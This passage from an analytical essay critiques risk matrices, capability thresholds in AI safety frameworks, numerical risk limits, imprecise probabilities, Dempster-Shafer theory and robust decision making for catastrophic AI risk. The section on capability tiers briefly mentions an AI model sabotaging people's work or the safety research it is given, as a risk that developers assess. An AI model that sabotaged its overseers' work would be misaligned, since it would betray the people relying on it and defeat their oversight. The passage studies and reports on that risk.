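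Risk matrices can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk "medium" if it is high on only one scale and "low" if it is low on both. Suppose also that each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has an expected loss of 0.09 and is rated medium, while one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated low. The same happens with any other pair of medium and low risks, because the low one always has the higher expected loss. Using the matrix to decide which of the two to deal with first would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

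The correlation is rarely that perfect, but AI risks follow the general pattern. Chatbots constantly make minor errors, while the worst disasters people worry about have never happened.

Cox also proposed a minimum standard called "weak consistency". As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, it requires every risk in the top category (red) to be larger than every risk in the bottom one (green). A red cell therefore can never share an edge with a green cell. Risks just on either side of the edge would be almost equal, and risk grows along the edge, so a green risk near the high end would be larger than a red risk near the low end.

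### Arbitrary scores

Many organisations rank their risks by multiplying the likelihood and severity scores. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices, and found that the rankings depended on arbitrary choices. A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers and a lesser risk in the other five. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the oil-industry magazine JPT, summarises their work.

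When a risk matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, the ranking can depend on whether 5 or 1 is the worst score. Suppose one risk has the lowest of five likelihoods and the highest of five severities, while another has the middle likelihood and the second-lowest severity. If 5 is the worst score, the first risk gets 1 × 5 = 5 and the second gets 3 × 2 = 6, so the second ranks higher. If 1 is the worst score, the first gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the second gets 3 × 4 = 12, so the first ranks higher because lower scores are worse.

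Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes to the ranges could reorder the risks, and that most of the papers coloured their cells inconsistently. In one of their examples, the top category covers any loss above $20 million, so a loss of $50 billion, about what BP lost from its 2010 oil spill, would get the same score as a loss 2,500 times smaller.

Weights cause similar problems. Wall describes a US Army matrix whose scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score, with no explanation of the weights. A highly likely catastrophe scores 4.0 and an almost certain but less serious event scores 3.8. Swapping the weights would put the second event ahead, at 4.2. Wall argues that the colours and weights stand in for how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, which likelihood and severity leave out. If a standards committee chooses the colours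 and weights, the matrix shows the committee's preferences.

### The practitioners' defence

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, accepts most of these results but thinks they apply mainly to badly designed matrices used without other analysis. In his work, a written threat assessment and other research come before the matrix, and the organisation decides how to spend its money later, without relying on the matrix's colours. He rarely plots more than about 30 risks, and finds that dealing well with the ten most important usually deals with the next 20 as well.

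Talbot also answers the common complaint that assessors avoid extreme scores. One study of information-technology projects found that 75% of scores were 3 or 4 out of 5. He argues that we should expect this, because organisations seldom record trivial risks and seldom survive long with likely disasters they haven't dealt with.

This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix to summarise other work, or as a quick check on simple jobs such as lifting heavy boxes. It is a weaker defence of using one to rank risks, because the tenfold matrix above has exact boundaries and still puts C ahead of A. Talbot also says that negatively correlated risks are difficult for any method, but multiplying probability by harm puts them in the right order if the estimates are sound. His point that many successful organisations use matrices proves little unless we know how many unsuccessful ones use them too.

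Neither side has good evidence about whether matrices improve decisions. Thomas and colleagues could not find a published study showing that they do, and Talbot complains that there is little research on the benefits of matrices. Weather services may be the best place to get evidence, because forecasters issue warnings often enough to learn from their mistakes, which nobody can do with AI catastrophes. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, report that forecasters increasingly use matrices to decide on warnings, and propose a way to evaluate the warnings.

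### Logarithmic bands and the PRA for AI table

Bands that grow by a constant factor repair some of these faults. With five equal bands of 20 percentage points, a one-in-a-million risk and a 19% risk would share the lowest band, but tenfold bands would put them five bands apart. Tenfold bands also make it valid to add scores, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. If each step on either scale is worth one point and no band is open-ended, a risk that scores at least two points more than another always has the higher expected harm. Risks with scores that are equal or one point apart can still be in the wrong order.

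Wisakanto and colleagues use mostly tenfold steps for likelihood in PRA for AI, their version of probabilistic risk assessment. However, their severity steps grow from 20-fold to about 140-fold. The final table of the method turns each combination into a rating from 0 to 9, shown here with the minimum number of deaths for each severity level:

| Probability | 1 | 20 | 700 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 500 million |
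|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
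| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Under 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table easily passes Cox's minimum test when risks are judged by deaths alone. The smallest risk rated 9 has 350,000 expected deaths, and the largest rated 0 has fewer than 0.01. Neighbouring ratings are much less reliable. A 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths (360,000 expected deaths) gets a 6, while an 11% chance of 800 deaths (88 expected deaths) gets a 7. The table therefore rates the second risk higher, although it is about 4,000 times smaller.

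This happens because the severity and likelihood steps differ in size. An increase from 800 deaths to 400 million crosses only two severity levels, while a drop from 11% to 0.09% crosses three likelihood levels. A fairer scoring rule would give one point for each tenfold step in likelihood and between 1.3 and 2.2 points for each step in severity, depending on its size.

The method's report card makes the problem worse because it shows only the highest rating in each group. If both risks belonged to the same group, the card would show only the rating of the one with 88 expected deaths.

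The top severity level has no upper limit, so it covers both 500 million deaths and human extinction. Extinction would kill about 16 times as many people, but many people would consider it far more than 16 times as bad. The top rating also covers a wide range of probabilities. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction from 90% to 2% would leave the rating at 9, and anyone who judged the safeguard by the rating would conclude it had achieved nothing. An assessor who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-billion chance must choose between a 6 and a 0, because that probability falls in the gap between the last two rows.

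### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government publishes a matrix of dangers to the country, and the latest edition covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely ones. Excluding those is sensible for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but it removes the extreme cases that may account for most of the expected harm.

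The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Officials estimate the chance of attacks over two years and the chance of other risks over five years, because attackers' plans can change quickly. An attack and an accident each given a 3% chance therefore share a column, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), each impact band for deaths is about five times as high as the one below, and the top band starts just above 1,000. A disaster that killed 1,001 people would therefore be in the same band as COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The 2026 matrix puts a future pandemic in the same cell as a failure of the water supply. Deaths are only one part of the impact score, and losing drinking water could disrupt the country severely, but the cell doesn't show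 which disaster would be worse or by how much.

Risk matrices use "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. Measured in deaths, the category begins just above 1,000 in the British register, at about a million on MIT FutureTech's scale for the 2025 Delphi study, and at 500 million in PRA for AI.

The British government leaves AI off its risk matrix. It classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses such risks separately because it considers probability and impact scores less useful for them. A member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis pointed instead to the chronic-risk analysis and to a separate register of AI risks kept by the science ministry. The guide to the 2026 edition still lists AI as chronic. But a sudden loss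 of control would fit the government's definition of an "acute" risk, a distinct event that needs an emergency response.

Officials do have to consider how AI affects the acute risks, such as cyberattacks, but the effect may not change a risk's position in the matrix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on water infrastructure has a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact of up to 200 deaths. If AI doubled the chance of such an attack from 8% to 16%, the attack would stay in the same cell. The government partly makes up for this by planning for common consequences, such as a loss of power or water, whatever the cause.

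### Capability tiers

Most AI developers' safety frameworks sort models instead of scenarios. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework had "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind's had "critical capability levels". The basic rule is that if tests show a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company needs certain safeguards before releasing it.

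Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the relevant thresholds. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold if it had added the required safeguards and carried out a further assessment. Unlike a risk matrix, this approach doesn't require anyone to combine two scores, but testers must still decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

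In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy that set the threshold.

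In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for four situations:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least as bad as COVID-19.
- A model with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
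- Models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

The policy no longer ties each threshold to a fixed safety level. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. For the first threshold, they would have to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about risk, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly", so two reviewers could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the argument succeeds.

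Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it won't promise to follow alone because careful developers could fall behind while careless ones set the pace. This is a real problem, but separating the two makes the thresholds less binding. If ten companies offer similar models, withdrawing one barely changes the total risk, so each company can argue that its own model adds almost no risk.

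### Risk tiers in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes such risk tiers a more formal commitment. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for which large-scale risks are acceptable, compare each model with them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. CSET explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on a model's capabilities, and set in advance, so that a company can't relax them just before a release. But each company chooses for itself how much risk is acceptable.

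Despite their name, these risk tiers don't have to include a probability or an amount of harm. METR's template for developers defines an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for cyberattacks by the sophistication of the attacks a model can carry out on its own. The code allows companies to include risk estimates in their tiers but doesn't require them.

Signing the code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A regulator can check whether a company applied its own tiers consistently, but two companies could both comply with the code while accepting very different risks.

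### Thresholds stated as risk

A more direct approach is to limit the risk itself, as regulators do for airliners. In the United States and Europe, any catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability below about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it.

Regulators derived that number from the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, so regulators allowed a new design one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They assumed an airliner could have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

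A government could divide up an allowance for AI in the same way. If it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-caused disaster that kills a million people, and ten developers each had ten ways to cause one, each way could have a probability of about one in a million per year. To set this limit, the government would have to state how much risk it accepts, which it can avoid when it sets a capability threshold. Whether a developer met the limit would depend on safeguards and access as well as capabilities. A model that can design a pathogen is much more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted laboratories can use it.

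The main objection is that nobody can measure such small risks in AI. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts they have tested. They don't assign a failure probability to software, but follow stricter rules for writing and checking the code when an error would be more dangerous. AI models are harder to check than ordinary flight software, so the aviation comparison also supports keeping some requirements that don't depend on a risk estimate.

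A numerical limit on catastrophe risk is also meaningless without a unit of exposure. If a billion people each used an AI system for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use would permit one catastrophe a day.

Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. The sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 study ended up far apart, on either side of 1%, so a developer could meet a 1% limit by asking only the sceptics. Capability tests can be biased too, but outsiders can repeat them.

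In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which developers use risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. Suppose 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon that could kill a million people, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI. If a government allows AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of such an attack, each person's chance could rise to 6 in 10 million. The capability threshold would then be the ability to make an attacker six times as likely to succeed. Researchers could test for an increase of that size in controlled trials on safer tasks.

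The calculation depends heavily on the number of attackers. If 2,000 people try instead of 200, the same limit lets each attacker's chance of success rise only 1.5-fold, so a model that triples that chance would go from acceptable to unacceptable without any change in its abilities. A company that published only the capability threshold would hide its assumption about the number of attackers from the intelligence agencies and other outsiders best placed to correct it.

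## Describing ignorance without a single probability

An analyst who doesn't know whether 200 or 2,000 people will try to make a biological weapon can pick one figure, average the two or report both. Picking one or averaging gives a single probability of an attack, but that number alone doesn't show how little the analyst knows. Several theories of probability and evidence are designed to represent this ignorance explicitly.

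### Ellsberg's urns

The classic argument for describing ignorance without a single probability is a pair of thought experiments by Ellsberg. In one, there are two urns that each hold 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 for drawing a particular colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black.

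No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn for a bet on black, they must think black has less than a 50% chance too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

The other experiment uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

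These choices break the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them. Yellow loses under both of the first two bets and wins under both of the others, so it should not affect either choice. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their choices after considering this conflict. Norman Dalkey, who later tested the Delphi method, broke the rule cheerfully.

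Ellsberg suggested that people give some weight to their best estimate and some to the worst case they consider reasonable:

score = ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case)

Here ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate. In his example ρ is a quarter, which gives these scores for the chance of winning:

| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 33% | 33% |
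| Black | 33% | 0% | 8% |
| Red or yellow | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| Black or yellow | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The player prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which is the common pattern. As the player learns more about the urn, ρ rises towards 1 and the preference for known odds fades.

It is less clear that the pattern is rational. People may suspect that whoever offers a bet on an unknown urn has filled it to make them lose. If players can choose the colour, they can remove this danger by tossing a coin to decide, which gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

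### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

An analyst can use the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. For the urn with three colours, every member gives red a probability of one-third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two-thirds. The ends of that range are the lower and upper probabilities of black.

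Ranges can also come from precise figures when nobody knows how two events are related. If their probabilities are p and q, the probability that both happen has these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times could fail together anywhere from never to once in 100 times, depending on how their failures are related. The chance that at least one of several events happens also has a range. The MIT-led Delphi panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each. If each chance is exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anything from 10% to 100%. It would be 85% if the risks were independent, but it could be higher because some catastrophes might make others less likely.

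A range doesn't tell anyone what to do, so a decision maker also needs a rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, studied the maxmin rule, which works out the lowest expected utility of each option across the whole set and picks the option for which this is highest. If C is the set of probabilities and u is utility, the value of an option f is:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C

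Suppose a government can allow the release of a new AI model now or delay it for a year to prepare defences, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10%. Immediate release is worth 10 units if all goes well and −500 in a catastrophe. Delayed release is worth 4 if all goes well and −50 in a catastrophe, because the defences would limit the damage.

| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 10% |
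|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9.5 | −41 |
| Delay | 3.9 | −1.4 |

The maxmin rule chooses delay, since −1.4 is better than −41. Someone using a single probability would choose immediate release if that probability was below about 1.3%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if they followed the maxmin rule. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two gambles must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The reason is that mixing can hedge against ignorance, as the coin toss does with the unknown urn. However, the set of probabilities in the theorem is inferred from the person's choices, and it may leave out some that the evidence allows. For example, Ellsberg's rule with ρ at a quarter gives the same choices as the maxmin rule with the range for black narrowed from 0–67% to 8–58%. The maxmin rule can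 therefore be mildly or extremely cautious, depending on who chooses the set and how.

### Caution and unwanted information

When the set of probabilities is wide, the maxmin rule can make the decision depend only on the most extreme one. In the example, raising the lower limit from 0.1% to 9% would not change the result, even though it would rule out nearly all the optimistic estimates. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, thinks the rule suits a regulator who wants a guarantee, but warns that it can be too conservative when the set is wide.

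The rule doesn't always favour restricting AI. Delay might leave people without a treatment that AI would have discovered, so the worst case of delay could be worse than that of immediate release. Ellsberg noted that his own rule favours familiar activities over new ones, perhaps even when the familiar ones are known to be very risky.

A less demanding approach is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows how this rule and the maxmin rule can use the same set. In the example, release is better at 0.1% and delay is better at 10%, so the less demanding rule recommends neither. It avoids extreme caution by not ranking the options in the hardest decisions.

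Bayesians, who represent a person's beliefs with a single set of probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, further object that if ignorance is described by a range of probabilities, evidence can replace a known probability with complete ignorance. Suppose a friend takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its opposite on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings, then tosses the coin. Before you look, the chance of heads is 50%. If you see the statement face up, the chance of heads becomes the chance that the statement is true, which for you could be anything from 0 to 100%. If you see its opposite, the range is the same. You therefore knew before looking that you would go from 50% to complete ignorance.

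Statisticians call this dilation, and it can make people pay to avoid information. A ticket that pays $100 for heads is worth $50 before you look at the evidence, but nothing afterwards under the maxmin rule. A Bayesian never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept an aversion to information that most economists would find absurd.

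In risk assessment, new information could widen the range of probabilities an analyst has to consider. Suppose an analyst knows that 1% of the requests to an AI system are malicious, but doesn't know how common each language is among the requests or how language relates to malice. Once the analyst learns the language of a request, the probability that it is malicious goes from exactly 1% to anywhere between 0 and 100%, whichever language it is. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) finds that when the original probability is close to 0 or 1, a person does much better by ignoring such information.

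Defenders of imprecise probabilities have some good replies. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that one rule for updating the set of probabilities may produce dilation where another does not. Iskandar measures the value of information by comparing plans made in advance. One such plan is to ignore the information, so the information can't have negative value. But this helps only if people can keep to the plan, and a regulator might find it hard to defend ignoring a published test result.

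A range from 0% to 100% also makes learning impossible. Suppose a test result is 1,000 times as likely if a model is safe as if it is dangerous. A person who began with a 99% probability of danger should drop to about 9%, but one who began at 100% should stay there. Because the range includes both 0% and 100%, no result of this kind can narrow it. To learn from the test, the analyst has to exclude the extremes before looking at the evidence, which requires the kind of judgement the range was supposed to avoid.

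Bayesians can also represent ignorance by how a probability changes with evidence. A person might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin that could have any bias. After ten heads in a row, the estimate for the fair coin should still be 50%, while the estimate for the other should rise to about 92% if every bias seemed equally likely at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures a real difference between the coins, but points out that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the fair one.

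### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, Lohn (2026) recommends using Dempster-Shafer theory to describe ignorance about AI catastrophes. The theory measures evidence for a claim separately from evidence against it. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it.

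Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. Only one side is certain to have a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show one is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

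In this theory, a source's unreliability also doesn't count as evidence for the opposite claim. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the Belief that Mustard is guilty is 0.8. The other 0.2 is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

For AI, Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: C for the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To convert the triplet into a probability, Lohn uses this formula:

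p = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies it to the 2023 study in which sceptical and concerned forecasters began with median estimates of 0.001 and 0.25. The two groups could in principle have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet [C, N, I] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
| Belief | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
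| Probability by Lohn's formula | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability if ignorance is split equally | 0.25 | 0.50 |

On these figures, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much remains unknown. That would help a sceptic, who could then concentrate on explaining why catastrophe is unlikely. But nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, and Lohn acknowledges that the two groups' arguments suggest different levels of Belief.

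### Turning ignorance into a probability

Lohn's formula leaves out I, so it gives the same probability to an expert who knows almost everything and one who knows almost nothing. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both become 0.25. In effect, the formula assumes that the unknown part would divide between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same ratio as the known part. That is reasonable for the die if someone revealed three sides at random, but much harder to justify when the known part is 0.4% of the total and was not a random sample.

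The formula gives its strangest results when one side has no evidence. If someone has a tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe and none against it, represented as [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100%. With no evidence either way, the result is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Philippe Smets, who developed a variant of the theory, instead split ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. This turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.50 instead of 0.25. The gap between the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the table shrinks from a factor of 250 to two, although their triplets are unchanged.

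An equal split is arbitrary too. If an analyst lists human extinction and permanent loss of control as separate outcomes, two of the three possibilities are catastrophes, so they receive two-thirds of the ignorance and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 0.67. Every conversion requires a judgement about what the analyst doesn't know, and a forecaster who states a probability directly has already made such a judgement.

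### Combining experts

There is a similar difficulty when analysts combine experts. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The calculation multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
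- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, for both Belief and Plausibility. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance from the start, there is no conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

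The figure of 0.042 is lower than either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources that both found more evidence against catastrophe than for it. When neither expert expresses any ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds. Ten such experts who each said 20% would produce a combined probability of about one in a million.

This makes sense only if 50% is the right starting point. If both experts started at 1% and separate evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined evidence should raise the probability to about 81%. If the experts had instead read the same reports, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for experts with no ignorance means taking the geometric mean of their odds. That gives about 17%. The appropriate answer could therefore be 4%, 17% or 81%, depending on where the experts started and whether they saw the same evidence,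 and their triplets include neither.

Lotfi Zadeh found a more dramatic problem with Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined belief in a tumour is 100%, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

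The usual defence of Dempster's rule is that each doctor left no room for error and gave the other's diagnosis no chance. Treating both doctors as 99% reliable cuts the combined Belief in a tumour from 100% to about 1.5% and gives meningitis and concussion about 49% each. This fixes the example, but the answer can depend heavily on a small allowance for doubt. In Lohn's example with two experts, treating each as 30% reliable makes Dempster's and Yager's rules nearly agree, with Belief at about 0.08 and Plausibility at about 0.58, but nobody has a record of catastrophe forecasts from which to estimate that 30%.

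### Clearer descriptions or better estimates

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as conceding that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl concluded in his 1990 article that the available ways of combining the evidence could not make use of this richness, and that updating beliefs by the theory's methods could leave people without a sound basis for decisions. He also interpreted Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be far lower than the probability that the claim is true.

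Plausibility has the opposite problem, because it is high for almost anything that people know little about. Lohn expects that high values for an AI catastrophe could motivate stronger policies on AI. But if experts know almost nothing about whether AI will prevent a catastrophe, the claim that it will also has a high Plausibility, and someone could use that to argue for faster development. A policymaker who looked at only one of the two claims would be misled.

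Lohn admits that different ways of combining evidence can produce "strange and varied outcomes", and that putting numbers on the strength of evidence is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable. Experts may be worse at rating evidence than at estimating probabilities, which they have practised more, though judging a source's reliability may sometimes be easier than judging whether its claims are true. Lohn mainly wants people to think and communicate more clearly about risk, and the argument doesn't depend on the method being more accurate.

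The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. This is a modest change and seems sound. An adviser who says 25% after finding substantial evidence on both sides would then give different answers from one who says 25% for lack of a better figure. The answers would be useful even if nobody combined them with a formula.

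Some evidence suggests that measures of ignorance can improve estimates as well as describe them. Lyon (2017) reports empirical results supporting a method that makes a group's combined estimate more accurate by accounting for how vague its members' opinions are. Researchers could test Lohn's triplets similarly by asking forecasters for them on questions that will soon have answers, then checking whether those who report less ignorance make smaller errors. They would need to reward precision, as Cooke's method does, or forecasters could avoid being wrong by always answering [0, 0, 1].

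## Choosing policies without agreed probabilities

Even if experts describe their ignorance perfectly, a government still has to decide what to do. The usual approach is to estimate how likely each future is, then choose the policy that does best on average. In robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, analysts start with possible policies, look for the conditions in which each one fails, and only then ask how likely those conditions are. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

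### How robust decision making works

Analysts begin by listing the policies, uncertainties, models and measures of success. Suppose a government is considering licences for powerful AI systems. The policies might differ in how capable a system must be before its developer needs a licence. The uncertainties might include how fast capabilities grow and how many people try to misuse the systems. The models, usually computer simulations, calculate what each policy would lead to under each set of assumptions. The measures of success might be deaths, economic growth and the cost of enforcement. Analysts keep these measures separate so that people who value them differently can use the same results.

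A computer then generates hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own set of values for the uncertain quantities. It simulates every policy in every future and records the results. The method resembles Monte Carlo simulation, except that the analysts don't treat the share of futures in which a policy fails as its probability of failure.

Next, a search algorithm looks for conditions that the failures have in common. Suppose licensing fails in 300 of 2,000 futures. In 320 of the 2,000, capabilities double within six months and more than 500 people attempt an attack. Licensing fails in 270 of those 320 futures (84%), which account for 90% of all its failures. Analysts can then revise the policy, perhaps by adding an emergency power to suspend licences, and run it again. They stop when the remaining failures seem too implausible or too expensive to prevent. The decision makers get a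 short list of policies and a description of the conditions under which each one fails.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert used the method to study whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-saving technology. They compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone and a combination of the two. They simulated people and firms with different preferences choosing how to use energy. These choices affected the economy and government policy, which in turn affected later choices. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) goes through the study step by step.

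Robalino and Lempert used a single number where the evidence was good, such as 280 parts per million for carbon dioxide before industrialisation, and a range where it was poor. For example, they let the percentage change in economic growth for each 1% change in energy costs be anything from 0 to 0.1. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them. They then found the five quantities that mattered most to the choice of policy, varied those, and held the rest at their averages.

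They scored each policy by its regret, the difference between its result and that of the best available policy in the same future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people and firms had different preferences and either the new technology offered large economies of scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities at the end of their analysis. They mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that breaks the classical assumptions about learning and scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. A minister could use the map without precise forecasts, because she would only need to judge which side of the line between the policies the probabilities fall on.

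The study doesn't show that governments make better choices when they use RDM. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run results of decisions made with it. The existing evaluations cover how decision makers use the tools and what they think of them.

### Plans with preset triggers

If a policy fails only under certain conditions, planners can sometimes fix it by deciding in advance how to change it if those conditions appear. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, which signs to watch, what level of each sign will trigger a change, and what the change will be. For example, a coastal town might build a low sea wall on wide foundations and commit to raising it once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres.

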